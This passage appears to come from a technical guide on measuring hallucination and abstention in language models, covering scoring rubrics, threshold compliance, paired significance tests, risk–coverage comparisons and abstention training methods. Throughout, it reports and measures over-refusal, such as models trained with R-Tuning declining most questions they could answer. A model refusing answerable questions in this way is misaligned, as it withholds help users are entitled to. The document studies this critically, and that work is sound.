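Kalai and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-5-mini when they repeated OpenAI's comparison of two small models. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and declined to answer 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and declined only 2.6%. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The ranking by accuracy reversed because GPT-5-mini no longer lost points by declining.

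The experiment shows which systems the scores would favour. It doesn't show that developers would build more honest models if leaderboards changed, and it can't measure how much hallucination comes from present incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* makes a similar point about the group's 2025 analysis, which names both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but doesn't separate their effects empirically. The paper presents its own experiments as a complement to that analysis, not a correction. SimpleQA contains no unanswerable questions, so the open-rubric results cover only wrong answers and over-refusal.

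### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric is most useful if a model changes its decisions when the penalty changes. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all but one comparison. Other studies in 2026 found weaker effects or none.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But across three sets of questions, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, the penalty had little effect on how often models abstained or on their stated confidence.

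The team then applied the answering rule on the models' behalf, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models listed. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used. But every score was still below zero, the score for always abstaining, because the models were often confident in wrong answers.

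A rise in abstention can also be misleading. Moon (2026) found this with smaller open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main experiment used four model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, for 12 versions in total. Moon used the rubric wording from Kalai and colleagues, with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

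| Instruction | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase it. A tester who used only the 75% threshold with the extra line would see 91% abstention and might conclude that the models were abstaining because of the stakes.

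Moon also compared each model's decisions on individual questions. If a model's confidence stays the same, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, one version did this on 40% of the questions, although the average was 13.5%. In some of these cases, the wording may have changed the model's confidence.

To test whether the models simply couldn't estimate their chance of being right, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some weighed their own view of the answer as well as the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate the failure to apply the rule.

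*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested GPT-4o and three open models on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, with instructions to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a stated threshold. The models used their confidence when deciding and abstained more at higher thresholds, but they did not follow the thresholds closely. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a random choice among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

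These studies differ in their models, questions and instructions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to go through the decision in steps, which may make the rule easier to apply. Some prompts also require the model to work out the confidence threshold itself. For example, one version in *Honesty over Accuracy (2025)* offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, which implies a 99% threshold, but the prompt only asks for the answer that maximises the expected reward.

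Equivalent scoring rules can also produce different behaviour. If abstaining earns *r* points and an error loses *L*, the threshold for answering is (*r* + *L*) / (1 + *L*), so raising either number should make a model more cautious. But Moon reports that in the prompting experiments in *I-CALM (2026)*, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. In Moon's own results at a 75% threshold, the abstention rate was 10% with one paraphrase of the rule and 35% with another.

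Open rubrics are still worth using when a model fails to follow a threshold, because the test has revealed a real weakness. But a single score should be interpreted with care. A low score at a penalty of 3 might come from poor knowledge, poor confidence estimates or disregard of the instruction, and each needs a different remedy.

### Other objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution to a stated penalty, while a closed rubric tests how cautious it is by default. A model could follow every stated penalty and still guess at a drug dose when the question states none.

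The harm from an error also depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with misstating how much weight a lift can carry. Even for the lift, overstating the limit is more dangerous than understating it. No single penalty suits all these cases. A closed test could set a different penalty for each question and check whether the model identifies which errors are serious, but the testers would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

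However, a hidden penalty for wrong answers makes comparisons between models depend partly on luck. A model that is cautious by default will do badly if the tester chose a penalty of 0 and well if the tester chose 3. Stating the penalty removes that luck, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding many correct answers. In their simulation, a model with a typical ability to tell the two apart must withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. Under the answering rule, this is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.7 times the reward for a correct answer, if the 5% is a share of answers given, or about 2 times, if it is a share of all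 questions.

When a model is unsure, Yona and colleagues would rather it answer with a hedge that reflects its actual uncertainty. They reserve "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence. This would preserve useful guesses, and Kalai and colleagues agree that benchmarks should be able to handle hedged answers. But it assumes that users notice the hedge and act on it. In an automated system that passes the answer straight to another program, a hedged error may do as much damage as a confident one. Scoring hedged answers would still require choosing a penalty for each level of confidence.

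### Choosing a penalty or reporting a range

If the tester knows how people will use the model, the penalty should come from that use. Both the benefit of a correct answer and the harm of an error have to be measured against what happens when the model abstains:

*L* = (extra harm from an incorrect answer) / (extra benefit from a correct answer)

Suppose a shop's chatbot hands the customer to staff whenever it abstains. A correct answer saves £5 of staff time, and an incorrect one costs £20 more than a handover. The penalty is 20/5 = 4, so the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If staff are busy and each handover costs more, correct answers save more and the penalty falls. When some errors do much more harm than others, as wrong allergy advice does compared with a wrong delivery time, the tester should use separate penalties and report the results separately.

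A general benchmark has no single use, so it should report scores at a range of penalties. The penalties 0, 1, 3 and 9 used by Kalai and colleagues are a sensible set. For a closed rubric, one run is enough, because the tester can calculate the score at any penalty from the counts, as with A and B. The tester can also report the penalty at which the ranking changes. For an open rubric, the tester has to rerun the questions at each penalty. Unanswerable questions are informative only when the penalty is above 0.

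Averaging penalty-scale scores over the range is risky because the largest penalty dominates the average. With a penalty of 9, mistakenly grading one correct answer as wrong lowers that question's score by ten points. The reward scale keeps every score between 0 and 1 but makes differences at high thresholds look small. In one of Moon's comparisons at a 90% threshold, a difference of 0.063 on the penalty scale was only 0.006 on the reward scale. That difference would have vanished if about three grades per model had changed.

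For each stated penalty, the tester should therefore report:

- the score, next to the score for always abstaining;
- the share of questions answered, and the accuracy on those;
- how many questions the model declined at a lower penalty but answered at a higher one.

The report should also give the wording of the rubric, preferably with results for a second wording. It should include results from a run with no stated penalty, since most people will use the model that way.

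## Testing whether an intervention made the model better or only more cautious

In the worked example, Model B outscores Model A at any error penalty above 1/6. Its score could be higher because it gives better answers, because it chooses better which questions to decline, or only because it declines more questions on a test that penalises errors. A tester can separate these explanations in five steps:

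1. Before seeing any results, name the rate that the intervention should improve and the largest acceptable loss on the rate that it might damage.
2. Run both versions on the same questions, with the same grader.
3. Tabulate how the outcome of each question changed.
4. Compare the versions at *matched coverage*, meaning when both answer the same share of questions.
5. Repeat the test with other training seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made in training) and on kinds of unanswerable question that the developers did not use.

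### Setting the acceptable loss

Suppose the developers changed Model A to make it hallucinate less. The tester would then check whether the hallucination rate fell on the 400 questions without an answer, and set a limit on how far the rate of correct answers may fall on the other 600. A limit on over-refusal would be less suitable, because over-refusal also rises when the model declines a question it would have got wrong. If the developers had wanted the model to decline less, the tester would instead limit the rise in hallucinations and wrong answers.

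Finding no significant drop in correct answering does not show that the intervention did no harm, although people often conclude that it does. Suppose the test had only 60 answerable questions, and B lost six of A's correct answers and gained three new ones. The loss would still be 5 percentage points, but a standard test would give a *p*-value of 0.51, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large. The true loss could be as high as 15 points.

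A *non-inferiority test* avoids this mistake by reversing the starting assumption. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, it assumes that the new version is worse by more than a chosen margin. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new version is, and accepts the intervention only if the whole interval is below the margin. A small test gives a wide interval, which makes the intervention harder to approve.

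The margin should depend on how much loss users can tolerate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, instead based its 2-point accuracy margin on the precision of the test. With 2,000 items and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about one point either way. The paper recommends a smaller margin for users to whom a wrong action is much worse than a review.

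The tester should also choose the margin before seeing the data. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3-point margin was chosen afterwards and that any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points would give the same verdicts. That range is narrow, so a margin chosen in advance might have led to different verdicts.

A margin also helps when a test is large enough to detect a trivial effect. In Moon's test of whether models apply a threshold to a stated probability, the average was 0.037 out of 1, clearly above zero (*p* < 0.001). But Moon had decided in advance that an upper limit below 0.10 would count as a clear "no", and so did not present the effect as a success.

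For Models A and B, we'll assume that the tester chose a margin of 2 points, or 12 of the 600 answerable questions.

### Tabulating how each question moved

The totals for A and B were compatible with many different changes to individual questions. Suppose the question-by-question results for the 600 answerable questions are:

| | B correct | B wrong | B declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 360 | 10 | 50 | 420 |
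| A wrong | 20 | 75 | 55 | 150 |
| A declines | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 390 | 90 | 120 | 600 |

Of the questions A answered correctly, B declined 50 and got 10 wrong, a loss of 60 correct answers. B gained 30 correct answers, 20 on questions A got wrong and 10 on questions A declined.

To check whether chance could explain the net loss of 30, the tester can use a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 510 questions that both versions got right or neither did. If the intervention had no effect on overall accuracy, each of the other 90 questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test statistic is

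(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.002), so the loss is probably real. When few questions change, the tester should calculate the probability exactly from the binomial distribution. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this when fewer than 25 questions change.

The same counts give the size of the loss and its 95% margin of error. With *n* questions,

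loss = (lost − gained) / *n* = 30/600 = 5 points

margin of error = 1.96 × √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/*n*) / *n* = 3.1 points

The interval for the loss runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points, almost all of it above 2. B fails the test because its loss could easily be more than 2 points.

If the tester had treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 600 questions, the interval would have run from −0.3 to 10.3 points and the test could not have ruled out zero loss. Pairing helps because questions that are easy or hard for both versions no longer add noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one across 40 comparisons of models from a public leaderboard.

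Kotawala's formula for the number of questions can be adapted to a non-inferiority test. If the intervention truly causes no loss, an 80% chance of passing requires about

*n* = 7.84 × *f* / *m*²

where *f* is the share of questions that change between correct and not correct, and *m* is the margin. In the example, *f* is 15% and *m* is 0.02, so the test needs about 2,900 answerable questions. With only 600, an intervention that did no harm would pass about one time in four. The tester should therefore have planned a larger test or accepted a wider margin.

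These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If many are variations on one original, as in RefusalBench, the tester can estimate the interval by resampling whole groups of related questions. In Kotawala's data, the test was too small to separate four of the nine adjacent pairs on the leaderboard. Allowing for groups of questions on the same subject raised that number to six.

### How much changes without any intervention

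Some of the 90 changes might have happened even if the tester had only run Model A again. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on 25,282 benchmark questions with the randomness in its output turned off. The runs should in theory have been identical, but 1.3% of the questions changed between correct and incorrect when they repeated the same command, and up to 2.8% changed when they used different hardware or software. They attribute this to rounding errors in the model's calculations.

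A model's verdicts on individual problems can change much more between runs than its totals do. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested models on flawed problems that they should reject and on valid counterparts. On one set of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

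Random changes do not bias McNemar's test, because they are equally likely to be losses or gains. But without a second run of A, the tester cannot attribute all 60 lost answers to the intervention. A user might also care less about answers that randomly appear in some runs and not others than about 60 that the new version always withholds.

Kübler and colleagues also found that compressing part of a model's working memory reduced its accuracy by a statistically significant 0.79 points (*p* < 0.0001). Anyone following an informal rule of ignoring drops below 2 points would have missed this. Whether a drop of that size matters depends on how the model is used, which a significance test doesn't take into account.

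The tester should also tabulate the 400 unanswerable questions. Suppose B declines 135 that A answered and answers 15 that A declined. The hallucination rate then falls by 30 percentage points, with an interval from about 25 to 35. The intervention reduced hallucination as intended but did not preserve correct answering.

Because the intervention must pass both tests, neither test needs a stricter standard. Developers would need a stricter standard for each rate if they could claim success when any one of several improved, because testing more rates makes it more likely that at least one will appear to improve by chance.

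### Matched coverage

The two tests do not show whether B is better at choosing what to decline. To find that out, the tester needs each version's *coverage*, the share of all questions that get a definite answer, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong.

| | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 51% |
| Model B | 64% | 39% |
| Model A, answers withheld at random | 64% | 51% |

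The last row shows the expected result of discarding 210 of Model A's 850 answers at random. On average, this removes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so the risk stays at 51%. Model B has a much lower risk at the same coverage, so it is not just more cautious than A.

Part of B's advantage comes from recognising questions that have no answer, because any answer to those is incorrect. But B also does better on the 600 answerable questions alone. A answers 95% of them with a risk of 26%, and B answers 80% with a risk of 19%. Withholding A's answers at random would again leave its risk unchanged.

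Random withholding is easy to beat, so a more demanding comparison is to give Model A a *confidence filter*, which scores each answer for how likely it is to be right and withholds the low-scoring ones. Making the filter stricter traces a *risk–coverage curve*. For example, suppose a model answers five questions and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

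| Answers kept | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% |

The five risks average about 20%. This average is called the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower is better. A model that abstains on its own gives only one point on such a graph, so the tester compares it with the filter at the same coverage.

To match Model B, a filter on Model A would have to withhold 210 answers, at least 180 of them (86%) incorrect. If an ordinary filter can do that, the developers could have got the same risk without changing the model, and could have adjusted the filter later for users who wanted more answers or fewer errors.

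Matched coverage can also show whether a model could choose its abstentions better with information it already has. Moon had 12 versions of small open models answer every question, then recorded which questions they declined when the prompt stated a threshold. For each version, Moon compared these abstentions with an equal number chosen by P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Per 100 abstentions, the models' own choices included 6.8 more questions they could answer correctly than the P(True) choices did (95% interval 1.2 to 12.2).

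This result is less secure than it seems. When Moon instead used a score based on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer, the difference was −5.9, with an interval that just included zero. Replacing the language-model grader with fixed rules changed the conclusion of that second comparison. Some models also gave different answers under the two prompts, so a forced answer isn't always the one the model would otherwise have given. Testers using this method should therefore check that the conclusion holds with another grader and when they include only questions whose answers stayed the same under both prompts.

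### Separating better answers from better abstention

Even at matched coverage, a trained model might have a lower risk because it learned to answer more questions correctly or because it is better at withholding answers that would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues derived a formula that separates these two effects. It starts from a model that answers every question and tracks what happens to each answer.

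They define *answering ability*, *G*<sub>ans</sub>, as the number of incorrect answers that become correct, minus the number of correct answers that become incorrect, divided by the number of questions still answered. *Distinguishing ability*, *G*<sub>dis</sub>, is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong. If *r*₀ is the starting model's risk and *c* is the new coverage, the new risk is

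risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*<sub>ans</sub> − *G*<sub>dis</sub> × (1 − *c*)/*c*

Suppose the starting model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After training, it corrects 5 of the 40 errors, gets 2 of the 60 correct answers wrong, and declines 30 questions, 22 of which it had got wrong and 8 right. That leaves 40 − 5 + 2 − 22 = 15 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 15/70, or 21.4%. The formula gives the same result:

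- *r*₀/*c* is 0.40/0.70, or 57.1%.
- *G*<sub>ans</sub> is (5 − 2)/70, or 4.3%.
- *G*<sub>dis</sub> is 22/30, or 73.3%, and multiplying it by 0.30/0.70 gives 31.4%.
- The risk is 57.1% − 4.3% − 31.4% = 21.4%.

If the model had declined questions at random and left its answers unchanged, its risk would have stayed at 40%. Of the 18.6-point improvement, 4.3 points come from better answers and 14.3 from choosing which questions to decline.

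The formula is exact because it only counts outcomes, but it scores each declined question by whether the starting model answered it correctly. If training replaces a wrong answer with the right one and the model still declines, the formula counts this as good abstention. The tester can find such cases by instructing the new model to answer every question, as in the check for lost knowledge.

Model A already declined some questions, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but the tester can count changes in the same way. B corrected 20 of A's 430 incorrect answers and withheld another 190. It also gave incorrect answers to 10 questions that A had answered correctly and 20 that A had declined. That leaves 430 − 20 − 190 + 10 + 20 = 250 incorrect answers. Almost all of B's improvement therefore comes from withholding answers. Of the 240 answers it newly withheld, 190 (79%) had been incorrect.

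### Abstention training compared with a confidence filter

Zhang and colleagues used their formula to find out what models gain from being trained to abstain. They first studied TruthRL, which trains a model with separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. They tested two versions of Qwen and one of Llama, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the factual questions in Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, they gave the untrained model a confidence filter and set its coverage to match the trained model's.

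They scored confidence in three ways. The simplest was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and another was P(True). The third was *semantic entropy*, for which the model answers the question ten more times and a program groups the answers by meaning. Confidence is low if the answers fall into many groups.

| Average over nine combinations | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
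|---|---|---|
| Filter using log-probability | 59.5% | 0% |
| Filter using P(True) | 74.8% | 0% |
| Filter using semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

A filter can't change the answers, so it adds nothing to answering ability, apart from tiny differences between runs. A filter using semantic entropy was on average as good as TruthRL at choosing what to decline, and the two were within 1.4 points of each other in all nine combinations. TruthRL still had the lower risk because training had improved its answers.

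A tester who used only the log-probability filter would have concluded that training made the model much better at abstaining. The comparison therefore depends on a strong filter.

This led Zhang and colleagues to develop TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), which trains models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and then adds a filter. Its best filter was a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. They compared TAPS with TruthRL and two other abstention training methods: R-Tuning, which uses examples labelled "sure" or "unsure", and UCPO, which adjusts its rewards during training.

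| Average risk at matched coverage | Abstention training | Untrained model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Against TruthRL, no reward for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| Against UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Coverage differs between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. A filter on the untrained model had a lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO, which suggests that this filter would be a useful check on any claim about abstention training.

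TAPS's advantage over TruthRL is less certain. Across three settings of the reward for abstaining, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points lower and won 17 of 27 comparisons, but this advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model in the study. TAPS was ahead by 5.1 points on that model and behind by an average of 0.3 points on the other two. The published averages come without confidence intervals or results from repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

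The evidence that TAPS gives greater control over coverage is stronger. A developer can change its coverage by moving the filter's threshold. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate experiment, the model answered nearly everything when abstentions received the same reward as errors. Coverage dropped abruptly when the reward for abstaining was slightly higher, and further increases had little consistent effect.

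A developer could also filter TruthRL's answers. On Qwen3-8B, this sometimes gave a lower risk than TAPS when coverage was low, but the filter could not recover answers that TruthRL had already withheld.

All the study's questions have answers, so the results don't show how well either method handles false premises or missing details. Each model was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, which is the easiest case for a probe. The probe also needs labelled answers, and semantic entropy needs ten extra responses per question. Zhang and colleagues excluded questions on which any compared method gave an unusable response, because most of these failures came from the untrained models and counting them as errors would have made TAPS look better than it is. A user would still want to know how often each system fails this way.

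The grader agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 responses. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, the grader did not give credit for a correct answer. It was about equally strict with untrained, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models, so its errors probably did not favour any of them by much.

### Training a separate selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also from October 2026, reached a compatible result with a different method. The team began with Qwen3-14B and a filter based on its P(True) score, which they had adjusted to match how often the answers were right. They then trained a separate *selector*, a modified copy of the model that judges whether an answer is correct. The original model still wrote all the answers, so the change in answering ability, in Zhang and colleagues' terms, was fixed at zero, and any improvement had to come from better choices about which answers to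 show.

The main test used 2,000 TriviaQA questions and confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. Across both thresholds, the selector raised average coverage from the original filter's 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the pooled error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. Much of the increase in coverage came from the 85% threshold, where the filter gave only two answers. At 65%, coverage was almost equal, at 40.2% for the filter and about 41% for the selector (calculated from the published scores), but the selector's error rate was still lower, at 16.2% compared with 23.0%.

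Zhang and colleagues' results show that a strong filter can choose which questions to answer as well as a model trained to abstain, and the selector results show that training can greatly improve a filter. Together, these results suggest that a developer who wants better abstention should first try a better confidence score, because it doesn't change the model's original answers or their accuracy.

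The same team also trained the answering model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. They tested three changes to the training, including whether the reward depended on the threshold in the prompt, and none gave a reliable improvement. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because each run used 504 questions, compared with 5,000 or 10,000 for Zhang and colleagues' models. The selector was also trained on more questions (2,000), so the difference between the two methods' results may partly reflect the amount of training data.

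### Other seeds and other questions

McNemar's test compares one particular trained Model B with Model A. To claim that their *method* works, developers need to train B more than once, because training involves random choices and each run produces a different model.

A single run can be misleading, as the reinforcement-learning results show. The table shows how the average TriviaQA score changed when the reward depended on the stated threshold, and when the trained selector replaced the original filter.

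| Change in score | Seed 17 | Seed 29 | Seed 43 | Average | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the threshold | +0.051 | +0.075 | −0.019 | +0.036 | −0.022 to +0.084 |
| Trained selector | +0.019 | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.018 | +0.010 to +0.026 |

The change in the reward would have looked more successful than the selector with only the first two seeds, but with all three, the interval for its gain includes zero. The selector's gain is smaller but almost the same for each seed.

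The team calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the seeds, keeping the two methods' results on each question paired. They had fixed five comparisons before the test and used 99% intervals to allow for all five. Three seeds still give little information about how much the results would vary over many training runs.

The conclusion can also change when the test uses new questions. When the team applied the same selector, without readjusting it, to 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open, the average score rose from −0.031 to −0.012. That was better than the original filter but worse than always abstaining, which scores 0. A later review of some of the automatic grades found correct answers marked as errors, but correcting those grades didn't establish that the score was above 0.

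NQ-Open is a new source of questions, but its questions have answers. An intervention meant to reduce hallucination also needs a test on new reasons to abstain. If the developers trained a model on invented names, it may have learned only to decline unfamiliar names. The tester could check this with questions that have false premises or missing details, along with matching answerable questions for each type. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from example responses often does not carry over to new subject areas.

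Liang and colleagues tested Abstain-R1 on two benchmarks not used in training, and it still declined unanswerable questions more often than before. This could reflect general caution, and ruling that out requires also measuring over-refusal on answerable questions from the same sources. Many of AbstentionBench's datasets allow this because they contain both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, 45% of them unanswerable, to test a model trained to abstain.

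That model had also learned to decline problems that were too hard for it, which would count as over-refusal under AbstentionBench's loose labels. Before blaming the intervention for a rise in over-refusal on a new benchmark, the tester should check whether the original model could answer the refused questions.

The tester should report results separately for each reason to abstain. If an intervention raises abstention by 40 points on questions about invented names but doesn't change it on questions with false premises, an equal mix of the two shows an average increase of 20 points, which is wrong for both types.

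### A reporting table

Any paper about an intervention could fill in the following table. The right-hand column gives the entries for Models A and B, including the parts of the test that the example leaves out.

| What to report | Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Target rate, named in advance | Hallucination: 70% to 40%, down 30 points (95% interval 25 to 35) |
| Rate to protect, and margin | Correct answering: 70% to 65%, down 5 points (1.9 to 8.1); fails the 2-point margin |
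| Other rates on should-answer questions | Over-refusal: 5% to 20%; wrong answers: 25% to 15% |
| Correct answers lost and gained | 60 lost (50 declined, 10 wrong); 30 gained |
| Coverage and risk | 85% and 51% before; 64% and 39% after |
| Old version's risk at the new coverage | 51% with random withholding; confidence filter not tested |
| Changes when the old version runs twice | Not tested |
| Number of training seeds | One |
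| Results on unseen reasons to abstain | Not tested |
| Grader, and its errors on each version | Not checked |

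## What training does to correct answering and abstention

Developers train models to abstain in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce example responses, some of which are "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Both can greatly reduce incorrect answers, but they often reduce correct ones too. Most of the studies test only questions that have answers, so they don't measure hallucination on unanswerable ones. In those studies, the share of questions a model declines also includes both over-refusal and honest abstention on facts the model never learned.

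### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels

R-Tuning is a fine-tuning method from 2024. In the version that later studies usually test, developers ask the model every question in a training set. They keep the reference answer for each question the model got right, replace the others with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the edited set.

Models trained this way decline many questions they could have answered. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a loss of more than a third of the correct answers on each. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, training the model on Natural Questions and testing it on that dataset and three others, all made up of questions with answers.

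| Before → after R-Tuning | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7% → 24.8% | 55.3% → 18.4% | 6.0% → 56.8% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% → 55.4% | 27.1% → 8.7% | 1.3% → 35.9% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 55.8% → 27.9% | 43.9% → 6.5% | 0.3% → 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 81.7% → 10.3% | 18.0% → 1.9% | 0.3% → 87.8% |

The most worrying result is on ARC-Challenge, where the model answered 82% of questions correctly before training on a different kind of question and declined to answer 88% afterward.

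Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training labels. One of these, *static conflict*, arises when two very similar questions get opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Training the model to decline one also pushes it to decline the other. They compared the model's last-layer activations for different questions and found many pairs with nearly matching activations but opposite labels.

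A *dynamic conflict* arises because the labels reflect what the model knew before training, and training changes that. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Among the MMLU questions where the model had originally given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for up to 69%, yet R-Tuning would still teach the model to decline those questions. On TriviaQA, only 12% to 23% improved, depending on the amount of fine-tuning data.

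The conflicts probably don't explain the whole loss. Training on R-Tuning's labels reduced Llama 3's correct answers far more on TriviaQA (66.8% to 45.4%) than on MMLU (66.8% to 63.9%), although dynamic conflicts were rarer on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with no "I don't know" labels, also lowered its TriviaQA accuracy to 55.0%, so about half of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself. The training sets also had four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one, which could make a model cautious even without conflicts.

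Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, selects the training questions more carefully:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is, for example by checking whether ten sampled answers agree.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already knows well, then measure again.
3. Discard any question that the model got wrong at first but that improved in step 2.
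4. From the rest, keep the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions with the least certain ones. Label the unknown ones "I don't know" and train the original model on both groups.

CRaFT, which is meant to reduce over-refusal, beat R-Tuning's labels on the CRaFT team's Truthful Helpfulness Score in all eight comparisons (two models on four tests). But in seven of the eight, the models declined more questions and gave fewer correct answers with CRaFT. On MMLU, Llama 3 declined 14.5% of questions with R-Tuning's labels and 37.1% with CRaFT.

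CRaFT's advantage is that it better selects which answers to withhold. In that MMLU comparison, it removed 10.6 percentage points of correct answers and 12.0 points of wrong ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 17 points of correct answers and only 6 points of wrong ones.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers encourages guessing, just as scoring by accuracy does. TruthRL, the method that Zhang and colleagues compared with confidence filters, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. With these values, which are the same as the net score's, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

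Gao and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, also reran TruthRL. On TriviaQA, Llama's correct answers fell from 71.6% to 61.4% and its wrong answers from 27.1% to 6.3%. Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers fell from 49.7% to 39.2% and its wrong answers from 33.3% to 8.6%. Each model lost about 10 points of correct answers and 21 to 25 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile at any error penalty above about 0.5. Llama also declined more often on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The share it declined rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and its correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

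Developers could apparently set the reward for abstaining to match how harmful an error would be. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. It kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward *r* for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The last two columns give the shares of correct, incorrect and declined questions.

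| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

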